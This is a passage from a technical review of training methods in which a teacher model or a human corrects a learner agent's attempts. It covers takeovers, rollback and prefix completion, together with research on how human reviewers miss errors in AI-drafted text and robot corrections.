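| Turn-by-turn mixture | 27.3% | 29.8% |

The mixture's lead over on-policy distillation is about 18 issues for the smaller learner and 17 for the larger one. Either lead could be partly due to luck, but their similarity is reassuring. The comparison with demonstrations is less even, because that baseline used only the 684 teacher rollouts that passed their tests, while the mixture drew on up to 2,560 rollouts and kept any that ended in a valid submission. When Li and colleagues matched the number of training samples for the 4B learner, the mixture still reached 26% on a 100-issue subset, while demonstrations peaked at 20%. The reinforcement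 learning baseline trained on only 293 tasks, so its low scores are weak evidence about that method in general.

Li and colleagues also measured how far the learner's token probabilities were from the teacher's in text the learner had written. When the learner trained on demonstrations, this divergence fell from about 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to 0.126 as training continued. It stayed near 0.10 when the learner trained on the mixture, as expected if sharing the turns reduces learner-induced distribution shift.

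### Taking over at a random turn

Lauffer and colleagues call their procedure *on-policy expert corrections*. The learner starts the task, and at a random turn between 0 and 30 a stronger model, the expert, takes over and finishes it. The expert receives the history in its own format and isn't told that another model wrote it. Of the states the expert responds to, only the one at the handover was produced entirely by the learner, and the data contains no expert answers for earlier states. Lauffer and colleagues acknowledge that DAgger's no-regret guarantee no longer applies.

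The larger learner, with 32 billion parameters, resolved 31.2% of SWE-bench Verified before this training. It reached 36.0% with 3,000 full demonstrations from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With 961 takeovers by the same expert and 961 demonstrations, it reached 39.0% from fewer rollouts in total, and with 2,000 demonstrations instead of 961, it reached 40.0%. In early experiments, combining takeovers and demonstrations also beat using either alone.

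These gains depended on filtering the training data. Lauffer and colleagues kept only rollouts whose patch passed every unit test, and trained only on the expert's turns. Training the 32B learner on its own turns as well lowered its score from 40.0% to 31.8%, which cancelled nearly all the benefit. The same change made no difference to a 7B learner's score.

Some rollouts passed the tests but were still poor training data, because the agent read the same files over and over before solving an easy task. Lauffer and colleagues therefore removed any rollout with the same action three times in a row or at least 20 consecutive file reads. This filter removed only 3.6% of the 32B learner's rollouts, but without it the score dropped to 36.4%. For the 7B learner, it removed 8.5%. Without it, that learner's score on SWE-bench Lite, another subset of the benchmark, fell from 17% to 11%, below the 13.3%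 it had scored before any of this training.

The best moment for a takeover is less clear. Lauffer and colleagues trained on equal numbers of early, middle or late takeovers, and the resulting models solved 31.0%, 32.4% and 32.6% of 500 issues. The largest difference is eight issues, which is little reason to wait. Random timing is also wasteful. The 32B learner could finish 36% of its training rollouts successfully by itself, so many takeovers must have interrupted attempts that needed no help.

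### How long a takeover should last

Lauffer and colleagues' expert always worked until the task was over. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) tests whether the expert could stop sooner. A learner first trains on full demonstrations, then attempts tasks those demonstrations already cover. A teacher takes over at a random turn of each attempt, either for a fixed number of turns or until the end. A fresh copy of the base model then trains on the demonstrations and takeovers together.

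The three test environments were HotpotQA (searching Wikipedia to answer questions), OpenThoughts-TB-Dev (command-line tasks), and ALFWorld (a text simulation of household chores). The table compares a short takeover with two alternatives, a single teacher turn and a takeover that runs to the end. Differences are in percentage points of accuracy.

| Environment (maximum turns) | Short takeover | Against one turn | Against finishing the task | Teacher cost saved against finishing |
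|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (5) | 2 turns | +0.4 | −0.1 | 14% |
| Command-line tasks (32) | 3 turns | +7.8 | −0.6 | 22% |
| ALFWorld (50) | 5 turns | +2.8 | −1.8 | 22% |

The advantage over a single turn is statistically clear in the first two environments but not in ALFWorld. Whether short takeovers are as good as complete ones is less certain. On the command-line tasks, the 95% interval for short takeovers relative to complete ones runs from 6.2 points worse to 5.0 points better, and in ALFWorld a three-turn takeover was clearly worse than having the teacher finish the task. Short takeovers do compare well with more demonstrations. On the command-line tasks, three teacher turns per attempt beat the best model trained only on demonstrations by 5.4 points, at 83% lower teacher cost.

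A one-turn takeover may end before it shows the learner how to recover. Much of a long takeover happens in states that the teacher created and the learner may seldom reach. Taking over for a few turns also lowers the average cost of each teacher action, because the teacher has to process the learner's whole history before its first action, but commercial providers typically charge only about a tenth as much for text that a model has just processed.

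A one-turn takeover amounts to relabelling one random state per attempt, and the way the team draws that state affects which attempts reviewers see most. Suppose half of the coding agent's attempts last 10 steps and half last 50. If the team draws the takeover step in advance, as a number from 1 to 50, and drops any attempt that ends sooner, only one in six takeovers will come from a short attempt. Lauffer and colleagues drew their turns in roughly this way. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* instead lets each attempt finish and then picks one of its turns, so every attempt counts equally. Drawing the step in advance is defensible because DAgger's own average loss counts every step equally, but it would send reviewers mostly to long attempts, some of which are long only because the agent is stuck in a loop.

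The same experiments support being selective about which attempts to correct. Discarding failed takeovers had no clear effect on accuracy in HotpotQA or ALFWorld, and it saved no teacher time because the teacher had already done the work. Taking over only attempts that the learner had failed reduced teacher use by 30% in HotpotQA and 42% in ALFWorld. Accuracy fell by 0.5 and 1.4 points, respectively, but only the HotpotQA drop was statistically clear. Yang and colleagues, however, found that distillation on failed problems alone lowered accuracy in every configuration. The two results are compatible because the training data in the takeover experiments also included the original demonstrations, and the only takeovers kept were those that rescued the attempt.

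### Letting a person decide when to take over

A coin toss or random draw doesn't depend on how the attempt is going. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) instead lets the human expert decide when to step in (HG stands for "human-gated"). The expert watches the learner drive, takes the wheel when the car seems to be getting into danger, steers back to safety and then returns control. Only the expert's own actions enter the dataset.

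In the tax example, the reviewer might not notice until step 16 that the model opened the wrong file at step 12. The data would then show how to recover from step 16 onwards, but not that opening the file was a mistake. A mistake that reviewers never notice would produce no data at all. These gaps also mean that DAgger's guarantee doesn't hold, because it requires the human's answer in every state, including those where the human saw nothing wrong.

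Kelly and colleagues designed HG-DAgger around the way people steer. If the car ignores the driver's steering, as it does under relabelling, the driver gets no feedback. If control passes back and forth at random, the car seems to respond late and the driver may over-correct. In simulation, DAgger's learner became unstable in later rounds, when the human had a smaller share of control, and they suspect that the labels had deteriorated. On a real car with simulated obstacles, the HG-DAgger learner never collided or left the road. The DAgger learner collided once and left the road once, and the behaviour cloning learner collided once and left the road six times. The test is limited evidence because it used only five obstacle layouts.

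The argument about delayed steering hardly applies to a coding agent, because the agent can wait for its reviewer. But a reviewer in control still sees the result of each action and can fix their own mistakes. The greater difficulty is noticing the agent's mistakes in time. Kelly and colleagues say that their method doesn't suit tasks where the human can't quickly recognise danger and react, and a wrong assumption at step 12 of a coding task may look harmless until the tests fail at step 45.

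### Recovering first, then correcting, then stopping

*RaC* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) studied what people should do after they take over. Operators controlled a two-armed robot through virtual-reality handsets and followed two rules. The first was to move the robot back to a familiar position from earlier in the task, then complete the current sub-task from there. The second was to end the rollout at that point, even if the task had further stages.

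The case for recovering first is that returning to an earlier state is usually easier to learn than making progress on the task. A robot that has bunched up a shirt can lay it down and start again in many acceptable ways, but only a few precise movements will get the hanger into the collar. Recovering also lets the learner retry. If it succeeds at a sub-task 60% of the time and its attempts are independent, it has a 94% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts.

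Ending the rollout saves the operator's time. After a takeover, any later stage starts from a state that the human and the learner produced together, which the learner might never reach alone. Hu and colleagues preferred to spend that time on earlier stages and wait until a better learner reached the later ones on its own.

Hu and colleagues' robot succeeded in 78.3% of trials on a shirt-hanging task after training on 5 hours of data. An earlier system needed about 89 hours to reach 75%, although on different equipment. Hu and colleagues also compared methods on this task themselves, and their protocol was at least twice as data-efficient as full demonstrations and beat HG-DAgger. On a simulated assembly task, ending rollouts after the takeover helped even without the recovery rule. Without explicit instructions, operators recorded only one frame of recovery for every three to ten frames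 of correction, so people may need to be told to show recovery.

For a coding agent, following these rules would mean undoing the edit to `reports/tax.py`, making the right edit in `billing/tax.py`, running the relevant test and stopping. This recovery would be less complete than the robot's. Hu and colleagues' robot acts on its current camera images and arm readings, so moving the arms back restores a familiar state. A language agent also acts on its history, which still contains the mistake after the edit is undone. No experiment described here tests whether RaC's advantage holds despite this difference.

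### Going back to the first mistake

A software environment can sometimes restore the history as well. *Speculative Rollback Correction for Quality-Diverse Web Agent Imitation* (2026) describes a procedure for agents that operate websites:

1. The learner takes up to three actions.
2. A teacher model reviews them and either accepts them all or names the first harmful one.
3. If an action was harmful, the system resets the website and replays everything before that action.
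4. The teacher supplies one corrective action from the restored state, and the learner continues.

The instructions tell the reviewer to accept any action that makes progress or does no harm, even if the reviewer would have chosen a different one. This would be a sensible rule for human reviewers too, since it stops them from spending time on differences of taste.

In the tax example, the correction would apply to step 12, just before the agent opens the wrong file. The data would therefore show how to avoid the mistake, whereas HG-DAgger's data would show how to recover from it. Rollback also weakens the guarantee, because the corrected path no longer includes the states that follow a mistake. If the trained agent opens the wrong file anyway, it may have seen few examples of what to do next. The web-agent procedure can reduce this problem by letting some rejected branches continue and keeping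 those that succeed.

On the WebArena-Infinity benchmark, a learner trained on expert demonstrations completed 25.3% of tasks, and further training on the rollback data raised this to 35.0%. The same comparison gives 20.4% for random takeover in the style of Lauffer and colleagues and 31.8% for correction after the attempt. But on a second benchmark, WebArena-Lite, correction after the attempt scored higher than rollback, at 26.8% against 24.0%. The figures for the two alternatives are listed with the number of teacher queries per task, so they may describe runs in which the teacher was helping.

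It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the corrections, because only 14.2% of the training examples were teacher actions after a rollback. Most of the rest were the learner's own actions in successful attempts, and training on those might have helped without any corrections. The evidence on review frequency is more direct. On three of the websites, reviewing every three actions gave the best success rate, 51.9%, and took 2,529 teacher queries, compared with 3,324 for reviewing every action. Reviewing every seven actions took even fewer queries and gave a success rate of 50.6%, so the exact interval doesn't seem to matter much.

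### What changes when people do the correcting

The largest difference is how long labeling takes. If the 2,560 rollouts in Li and colleagues' experiment lasted 40 turns each, the teacher wrote about 100,000 actions. At two minutes per action, human reviewers would need roughly 3,400 hours to write that many. If they instead spent ten minutes reading each attempt and then took over for three steps, the same number of attempts would take about 680 hours.

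Reading time is also a reason to prefer short takeovers to single corrections. Under the same assumptions, one corrected step takes 12 minutes, three take 16 minutes, and 25 take an hour, so the time per step falls from 12 minutes to about 5 and then to 2.4. Most of this reduction comes within the first few steps, while the states are still close to those the learner reached.

Human error complicates the choice of length. If each of the coding agent's corrections independently has a 10% chance of being wrong, a three-step takeover is free of errors 73% of the time and a 25-step takeover only 7% of the time. But a reviewer who works to the end can notice and repair some of these errors, and unit tests can reject the attempts that still fail. A short takeover usually ends before there is anything to test. One compromise is to train only on the first few steps of each takeover but let a model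 continue from there, then use the tests to check whether the reviewer left the task in a solvable state. Neither method would catch every wrong step, as Lauffer and colleagues' looping but successful rollouts show. The 10% figure may also be too low for takeovers if a confusing history misleads the reviewer.

Random timing is also a poor fit when the corrector is a person rather than a model, because taking over an attempt that is going well wastes the reviewer's effort. If automatic tests exist, reviewers can start with failed attempts, find the first harmful step and work from there. Reviewing a small random sample of the other attempts is still worthwhile, because some mistakes pass the tests.

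Finally, a teacher model produces actions in the learner's format, but a programmer who takes over might make one large change in their own editor. The team has to either turn that change into tool calls the agent could have made or have the programmer work through the agent's tools from the start.

### Matching the procedure to the situation

For most teams with human reviewers and a coding agent, the best starting point is probably to have the reviewer take over briefly from a failed attempt, with rollback where the environment allows it. This is a judgement based on robotics results and on experiments that used a model as the corrector. None of these experiments compared the procedures when people were correcting a language agent.

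| Procedure | Situations it suits | Main drawback with human correctors |
|---|---|---|
| Relabel every step | Short tasks, or a cheap and accurate model as the corrector | Very many labels, all untested |
| Mix learner and corrector turn by turn | A weak learner that rarely finishes alone, with a model as the corrector | Constant switching, and a label at every turn |
| Take over at a random turn | Long tasks with automatic tests, where nobody can say in advance which steps are hard | Interrupts attempts that are going well |
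| Take over when a human judges it necessary | Live work where mistakes are visible and dangerous | Needs constant attention and misses hidden mistakes |
| Take over, recover, correct and stop | Tasks with separate stages, where the learner can undo a mistake and retry | Reviewers need training to show recovery |
| Roll back to the first mistake | Code sandboxes and test websites that can reset exactly, especially when mistakes are hard to undo | Reviewers must find the first harmful step, and the data shows little recovery |

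## How people err when they correct a model

Most studies comparing ways to intervene used a model as the corrector, so they provide little evidence about the mistakes people make. More direct evidence comes from robotics, where a person labels a robot's movements or takes control of it, and from studies of people checking or editing text drafted by AI.

### Labelling a robot's states after the fact

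In *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations* (Laskey, Chuck and colleagues, 2016), ten students taught a robot arm to push one object out of a cluster of four until its centre was at least 10 cm from the others. They demonstrated the task by driving the arm with a game controller. They also relabelled the arm's own attempts by watching a half-speed video of it following its current policy and using a mouse to mark the movement it should have made. Policies trained on 60 demonstrations by each student succeeded about 60% of the time, compared with about 40% for policies trained on 20 demonstrations and 40 relabelled attempts, collected over two rounds.

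Ross and colleagues had found the opposite in Super Tux Kart, where a person also supplied the labels. The learner may explain the difference, since theirs was a linear model and the robot arm used a deep neural network. Laskey and colleagues tested this explanation in 100 random grid worlds, with a program as a perfect corrector. Relabelling beat demonstrations when the learner was a linear classifier, but the two did equally well when it was a deep decision tree. This was still true when 30% of the labels were random, although both methods needed more data. A more expressive learner could therefore explain why relabelling lost its advantage, but not why it did 20 points worse than demonstrations with real people.

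One possible reason is that relabelling leads to states that are harder to learn from. The arm's failed attempts ended in positions where it had to back up or change direction sharply, which the students rarely needed to do when they drove it themselves. Policies trained on relabelled data also made larger errors on held-out attempts (3.4 mm per movement, compared with 2.1 mm), but the difference is only slightly larger than its standard error, so it is weak evidence.

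Laskey and colleagues also prove that hard states can, in principle, harm a policy permanently. In their example, the policy can only go left every time or right every time, and left is better. If an unlucky first batch of demonstrations makes the policy go right, most of the states it then visits are on the right-hand side, where going right is the correct answer. The new labels from those states outnumber the one that marks the original mistake, so the policy keeps going right however many rounds follow. This is consistent with DAgger's guarantee, which compares the learner with the best policy for the states it visited, though a better policy may visit different states. The example depends on the learner being unable to go left in one place and right in another.

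The other possible reason is that people label badly, and the evidence for this is more direct. Five of the students each drove the arm for five more demonstrations, then tried to mark the same movements in the labelling interface. The correlation between a student's movements and the same student's labels was 0.60 for rotation and 0.22 for extending the arm. The students had already chosen an action in every state they labelled, but they still could not reproduce those actions accurately.

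Someone driving the arm sees the effect of each movement and adjusts the next one, but someone labeling a video has to predict the effect. Some of the mismatch could also come from translating a joystick movement into a mouse stroke, and the test can't separate the two causes. The test may understate the problem, since the students' own attempts were probably easier to label than the robot's failures.

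### What people do when they take over

People who take over from a robot don't have to predict what each action will do, because they see the result. Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) found in *Q-OIL* that people's takeovers were still worse than their demonstrations. Eight people who knew how to operate a robot remotely each supervised a simulated arm on three manipulation tasks while it learned by trial and error. People controlled the arm for about 40,000 of the roughly 200,000 steps recorded across the 24 runs.

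To grade the human actions, Teegavarapu and colleagues trained a strong reference policy for each task and estimated how many steps it would need to finish from any point. The score for action $a$ in state $s$ is

$$\text{suboptimality}(s,a)=\frac{n(s,a)}{n(s,a^\star)}$$

where $n(s,a)$ is the number of steps to the goal after taking $a$, and $a^\star$ is the best action. A perfect action scores 1. Demonstrations averaged 1.91 and takeovers 3.16. In 30.1% of takeovers, the person left the robot further from the goal than it had been at the start. The human action was better than the robot's own in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections, so being overruled was weak evidence that the robot's action was worse.

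These figures probably overstate how poor the corrections were as training data. Hu and colleagues told their operators to move the robot back to a familiar position before correcting it, and this scoring would count that move as lost progress. Operators also take over in awkward states, where they may need a few movements to regain control. The scores depend on estimates from a trained model, which may be less accurate in states that the reference policy seldom visits.

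People also tended to take over when the robot's progress had stalled or reversed over the preceding steps, whereas many simulations assume they step in when it takes a bad action. The robot's actions were about as good just before a takeover as at other times. On held-out data, a rule based on recent progress identified 61% of the steps where people intervened, compared with 45% for a rule based on the quality of the latest action. Progress is still a crude predictor, since only 17.5% of the interventions it predicted happened.

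A takeover therefore marks the point where someone lost patience with an attempt, which may be well after the action that spoiled it. A person would probably take over from a coding agent that read the same file five times, but might not take over from one that quickly wrote a plausible fix to the wrong function, because the attempt would seem to be going well.

Teegavarapu and colleagues also compared people's corrections with the trained robot's actions in the same states. The robot's actions scored at least as well, although the people and the robot both succeeded at roughly 70–80% of attempts. The researchers conclude that the two often followed different strategies, such as grasping an object from the left or from the right. The evidence for this is indirect, because less skilful human actions could produce the same gap in scores. Still, a person who takes over rarely knows what the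 learner was about to try, and a sound correction can be of little use to the learner if it follows a different plan. The researchers' training method therefore uses corrections as hints about what to explore rather than as answers to copy.

The study also shows that the choice of simulated corrector can decide which training method looks best. Four people supervised six training methods, and Teegavarapu and colleagues ranked the methods by final success. A simulated corrector that stepped in when progress stalled produced the same ranking, while simulated correctors that stepped in at random, or after a bad action, produced different rankings. The progress-based corrector had an advantage, because the researchers had tuned it on human data from similar tasks.

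### Corrections that come late

People who wait for progress to stall often step in late. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026) reports that human experts supervising a simulated car sometimes did not react in time, and sometimes saw the car drifting but waited to see whether it would recover. In some cases they took control too late to prevent a crash.

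As in the tax example, a late takeover shows the learner how to recover but not how to avoid the first mistake. To measure the effect, Zhu and colleagues trained a simulated walking robot on three equally large datasets that differed in how late the corrections came. The robot was too hard for people to control, so a program made the corrections. The average reward was 4,165 with short delays, 3,714 with average delays and 3,343 with long ones. Attempts that ended early, usually a sign of a fall, were about three times as common with long delays as with short ones. The experiment did not measure how late people's corrections typically are.

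Late corrections cause a further problem if a team treats every step that nobody interrupted as approved. In the driving experiments, one training method assumed that states well before a takeover were good. On a busy highway, the resulting car crashed or left the road in every test, compared with 85% of tests when training used only the experts' own actions. But at a roundabout and an intersection, the same method did slightly better than training on the experts' actions alone. If a reviewer doesn't correct a coding agent until step 16, the same assumption might add the agent's mistake at step 12 to the training data as an example to follow.

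The experts could often say afterwards how late they had been. Zhu and colleagues asked them to rate each takeover on a four-point scale, from a minor slip to a crash they could no longer prevent. Their method uses these ratings to estimate which of the preceding actions were bad, then trains the car to avoid them. The share of highway tests that ended in a crash or off the road fell to 34%. Part of the gain came from additional drives with no supervisor, without which the share was 50%. The share was 58% when the ratings came from a preset schedule instead of the experts' judgement. It may therefore be worth recording reviewers' rough estimates of how long ago something went wrong, since they take little effort to give.

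### Faults that people miss in text

A person who checks a finished text does not have to steer and can take as long as necessary. The main danger is that they accept an error. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Bias in the Loop*, where 2,784 crowdworkers checked greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. Each worker saw ten suggested figures labelled as coming from an AI system, though the researchers had written them. Only the last seven counted towards the results, and four of those were wrong.

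People caught some types of error far more often than others. They flagged a misspelled number 82% of the time and a figure from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions about 77% of the time, but they flagged a breach of the task's definitions only 31% of the time. People also rejected correct suggestions they didn't understand. In one table, only 21% of workers accepted a correct figure, because recognising that it was right required knowing two ways to account for emissions from electricity.

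Workers also missed more errors when correcting took more effort. Half had to type the right value whenever they rejected a suggestion, and the other half only had to mark it wrong. Those who had to type missed more errors but made fewer needless changes, so accuracy was about the same in both groups (68% and 66%). Editing a draft always takes more effort than accepting it, so edits collected from ordinary use probably contain more missed errors than needless changes. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of workers made no clear difference.

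Attitudes to AI predicted performance even though the task had objectively right answers. Beck and colleagues surveyed some of the workers a week before the task. Those who viewed AI and automation more favourably accepted more wrong suggestions and were less accurate overall, while sceptics caught more errors but also rejected more correct suggestions. Only 1,230 workers completed both the survey and the task, and the researchers could not assign attitudes at random, so something else about the sceptics might explain the difference. If the pattern holds more widely, a company that relies on its most enthusiastic users for corrections could collect data with unusually many missed errors.

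Experts miss errors too. Minder, Mestivier and Kübler (2026), in *Machine Translation and Post-Editing*, studied people who edited French machine translations of scientific abstracts about language technology. One group consisted of 16 researchers in that field, who were encouraged to edit translations of their own papers. The other had four members, including translators, linguists and students. The table shows the results for the 24 translations that both groups edited.

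| | Researchers in the field | Translators and linguists |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty passages fixed | 255 (72%) | 194 (54%) |
| Faulty passages changed but still wrong | 30 (8%) | 33 (9%) |
| Faulty passages left alone | 68 (19%) | 131 (37%) |
| Correct passages made wrong | 33 | 26 |
| Correct passages changed without harm | 99 | 49 |

The researchers' column covers 417 changed passages. In 63 of these, or 15%, the result was wrong, either because the edit did not fix the fault or because it created a new one. For the translators and linguists, the share was 20%. The assumption that 10% of a coding agent's corrections are wrong may therefore be optimistic, although a passage in a translation is not equivalent to a step in a coding task. Almost a quarter of the researchers' edits replaced one acceptable wording with another, so a change often did not mean that the original passage was faulty.

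The comparison between the groups is less certain because most of the researchers knew their texts unusually well and the second group was very small. Still, the researchers used better terminology, while the second group's translations contained proportionally fewer errors of meaning.

Most physicians also let errors through in a simulation that Biro and colleagues published in 2025. Twenty primary care physicians reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages, and four of the drafts contained errors, according to PCMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) describes these errors as factual inaccuracies or potentially harmful omissions. It reports that 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts were sent entirely unedited and that 13 to 15 of the physicians did not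 adequately address the errors. Some physicians must therefore have edited a faulty draft without fixing its error, which makes their edits partial corrections. Medical Economics reports that all but one physician sent at least one reply containing an error, yet 75% of the physicians considered the drafts safe.

Human review can still remove most serious errors. *For the record*, a review of speech technology in clinical documentation, cites a study in which human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. The drafts in that study came from speech recognition, so many of the errors were probably garbled words, which are easy to spot. The paper also warns that omissions may be particularly hard to find, because they leave nothing wrong on the page.

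### Faults that the draft induces

Do, Mirani and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?*, show how the draft can affect what people notice. They asked 30 novices to write audio descriptions, which narrate a video's visual content for blind viewers. Each person described one video from scratch and edited AI drafts for four others. Two drafts came from a minimal prompt, and two came from a system that followed professional guidelines. The system's drafts were shorter, less repetitive and better timed.

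In one cooking video, both drafts left out an on-screen instruction to add half a teaspoon of baking powder. The instruction was included by 14 of 16 people who wrote from scratch, 5 of 8 who edited the better draft, and 1 of 6 who edited the worse one. These groups are too small to show that the better draft helped people notice the omission, but the difference between editing the worse draft and writing from scratch is unlikely to be chance. People with the worse draft may have focused on the text already there, since novices deleted an average of 11.3 passages from each draft of that kind, compared with 1.1 from each of the better drafts.

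Editors often missed errors in fluent drafts. One of the better drafts told viewers of an origami video to turn the paper 45 degrees when the video showed a turn of 90 degrees, and only 1 of 13 editors corrected it. Another put a circle in the wrong place when describing a diagram, and only 2 of 15 editors revised the sentence. When Do and colleagues classified the reasons for every deletion, they found that editors never deleted a passage from the better drafts for being untrue. Someone who looked only at those deletions might conclude that the drafts contained no false statements.

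Editors also followed the draft's wording while fixing its content. One person editing a description of a clip from the film *Tangled* added a missing action but kept calling the main character "the woman", as the draft had, instead of Rapunzel. This is an example of *anchoring*, the tendency to stay close to an initial suggestion even when it is poor. A single example can't show how common anchoring is, but it suggests that an edited text partly reflects how the model writes.

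Other editors introduced new errors. One person changed "chili sauce" to "ketchup", although the video showed only a red sauce. The model had taken the right name from the video's written description, which the editing tool did not display. Jeong and colleagues' clinicians, by contrast, added facts that the model had no access to. When editors can't see all the information the model used, they can replace a correct detail with a guess.

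### Error rates that change with the learner

In Sriraman and colleagues' model, the corrector has a single error rate, η, which does not depend on what the learner wrote. The studies of people suggest that the error rate should depend on both the state $s$ and the learner's output $y$, written $\eta(s,y)$. For the same task, a person may include the baking powder when writing from scratch but fail to notice that it is missing when editing a draft.

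The share of errors that reviewers miss can then change from one round of training to the next, even if the reviewers stay the same. Suppose an early model makes 80 obvious errors and 20 breaches of a subtle rule, and reviewers catch 82% of the obvious errors and 31% of the subtle ones, as Beck and colleagues' crowdworkers did. They miss about 28 of the 100 errors. If training then cuts the obvious errors to 10 but leaves all 20 subtle ones, the same reviewers miss about 16 of 30. They miss fewer errors in total, but the share they miss rises from 28% to 52%.

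Needless changes could follow a similar pattern. The researchers who edited translations fixed 255 faulty passages and damaged 33 correct ones. If the machine translation had contained a tenth as many faults and they had still damaged 33 correct passages, they would have damaged more passages than they fixed. But people probably leave good drafts alone more often, as the novices in Do and colleagues' study did, so the damage would fall too, though how quickly is unknown.

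Editing a better draft does not always produce a better final text. Of the three translation systems that Minder and colleagues compared, DeepL produced the best raw translations, but Systran's scored higher after editing (89.7 compared with 84.5 out of 100). Texts edited by translators and linguists tended to be better when the machine's output was better, while texts edited by researchers were about as good even when they started from the worst system's output.

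Growing trust might also change how often people err. Zhu and colleagues expect experts to become less attentive as the learner improves, but their experiment didn't test this, because they told experts to be more tolerant over time. Beck and colleagues tested a related idea by making the first three of ten suggestions either all right or all wrong, which had no meaningful effect on how people judged the other seven. Ten suggestions may be too few for trust to develop, and none of these experiments followed the same reviewers through successive versions of a language model. For now, the changing mix of errors is a better-supported reason than trust to expect that an error rate measured on one model won't hold for the next.

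### Which robotics findings carry over to text

People who correct language agents probably also find it hard to label without feedback. A programmer who writes the right command for step 14 without running it has to guess what it would return, much as the students had to guess how the objects would move. The effect is less likely to be as large, because the programmer types the command with or without feedback and has no joystick movement to translate. Someone who edits a finished email can read the result immediately, so this problem hardly arises.

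People who watch an agent work probably also wait until progress stalls before correcting it. Waiting may do more harm in text, since a coding agent's mistake can stay hidden for many steps. Unlike a driver, a late reviewer can still scroll back and find the first mistake, but has to make the effort to look for it.

It is harder to say whether people's corrections of text are worse than what they would have written themselves. The missing baking powder suggests they are. But the researchers who edited translations raised the average quality score from 62 to 87, and nobody measured how well they would have translated the same abstracts from scratch. Beck and colleagues' experiment also had no group that worked without suggestions. A reviewer who takes over a half-finished coding task inherits changes they didn't make, which could hamper them as an awkward grasp hampers a robot operator.

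Differences in strategy are probably at least as common in text as in robotics, since most programming tasks have several good solutions and most paragraphs can be written well in many ways. A reviewer may abandon an agent's workable plan only because they would have started differently. Counting every such takeover as a mistake by the agent would overstate its error rate.

Robotics offers little guidance on anchoring or on errors left in a finished draft. A person who takes over a robot produces the next movement from scratch, but a person who edits a text keeps most of what the model wrote, so the sentences they leave unchanged also become part of the correction.

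## When the learner's mistakes also mislead the corrector

An unfinished attempt can mislead whoever takes it over, as a flawed draft can mislead its editor. DAgger's guarantee barely accounts for this, because a competent corrector would rarely reach some of the learner's states and may handle them badly. If so, the recoverability constant $u$ is large, and matching the corrector helps little.

This effect is hard to measure in people, because a reviewer who has already solved a task can't come to it fresh a second time. A teacher model can start fresh each time, and in 2026 several research groups used this to test the teachers in on-policy distillation, mostly on mathematics problems, where a program can check the final answer.

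### How well a teacher finishes what the learner began

The groups all used roughly the same procedure, known as prefix completion:

1. The learner writes a complete solution $y$ of $L$ tokens.
2. The experimenters keep only the first part of it, a fraction $r$.
3. The teacher writes a continuation $c$. It can contradict the learner's text but can't delete or change it.
4. A program checks the final answer.

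The result is the teacher's accuracy at each length,

$$A(r)=\Pr\left[\,y_{1:\lfloor rL\rfloor}\ \text{followed by}\ c\ \text{ends in the right answer}\,\right]$$

where $A(0)$ is the teacher's accuracy when it works alone.

In *O²PD*, Zu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had a learner (1.7 billion parameters) and a teacher (4 billion) continue each other's partial solutions to problems from MATH500, a set of 500 competition-style problems. Alone, the learner solved 73.8% of the problems and the teacher 85.8%. The teacher's accuracy fell as the learner's partial solutions got longer, while the learner's accuracy rose when it was given longer partial solutions by the teacher. *Fast and Effective On-policy Distillation from Reasoning Prefixes* (2026) also reports that untrained learners did better on AIME problems when they continued a solution begun by a teacher.

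The fall can be steep. The first row below comes from *Less is More* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026), which used MATH500. The other two come from *Meet Students Where They Are* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) and are averages over five sets of competition problems.

| Teacher | Learner alone | Teacher alone | Teacher after a learner's beginning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 51.0% | 65.3% | 62.7% after 100 tokens, 51.8% after 300 |
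| Qwen3-4B | 12.5% | 61.0% | 28.9% after half the solution, 22.4% after 90% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 29.6% | 46.6% | 37.1% after half the solution, 36.5% after 90% |

A learner that continues its own partial solution is writing a normal solution, so its average accuracy is the same at every $r$. Its accuracy without a corrector is therefore the natural baseline. Qwen3-4B is 48 points more accurate than its learner when both start from the problem, but only 10 points more accurate when it continues from the first 90% of the learner's solution.

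The length of the inherited text is unlikely to explain the fall in accuracy by itself, although *Meet Students Where They Are* lists as a limitation that no teacher continued its own beginnings. The baseline argument applies to teachers too, so a teacher that continued its own beginnings should average the same accuracy as it does alone, unless it ran out of room to finish. It is less clear how much of the fall comes from the learner's errors and how much from its unfamiliar way of writing.

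### Correct and incorrect beginnings

In self-distillation, one model acts as both learner and teacher, but the teacher copy also sees a reference solution. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation*, compared the beginnings of learner solutions that ended in the right answer with the beginnings of those that didn't. The teacher's accuracy dropped markedly as beginnings from incorrect solutions got longer, but held steady or improved with longer beginnings from correct ones.

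This contrast is partly to be expected, since a longer piece of a correct solution leaves less to get wrong. The result for incorrect solutions is more surprising, because the teacher had the reference solution and still did worse. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) describes a related experiment in which showing a teacher more of the learner's mistaken reasoning moved its preference from the correct answer towards the learner's wrong one.

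### Why good labels may not add up to a correction

Relabelling a failed attempt has a further problem that would remain even with a perfect teacher. *Trajectory-Refined Distillation* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term *prefix failure* for a beginning that can't lead to the right answer unless the writer takes something back. After such a beginning, a good teacher gives high probability to a word such as "Wait", which would start a correction. But the learner's text is fixed and continues with a different word. The mistake still stands at the next position, so the teacher's best answer there is again "Wait", and the labels never show how to finish the correction.

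The same thing can happen when a person relabels a coding agent's steps. Suppose the agent edits `reports/tax.py` by mistake and carries on. The right label at step 14 is to undo the edit, and it is still the right label at step 15 because the agent didn't undo it. No label shows what to do after the edit is undone. A takeover avoids this because each of the corrector's actions leads to the next state.

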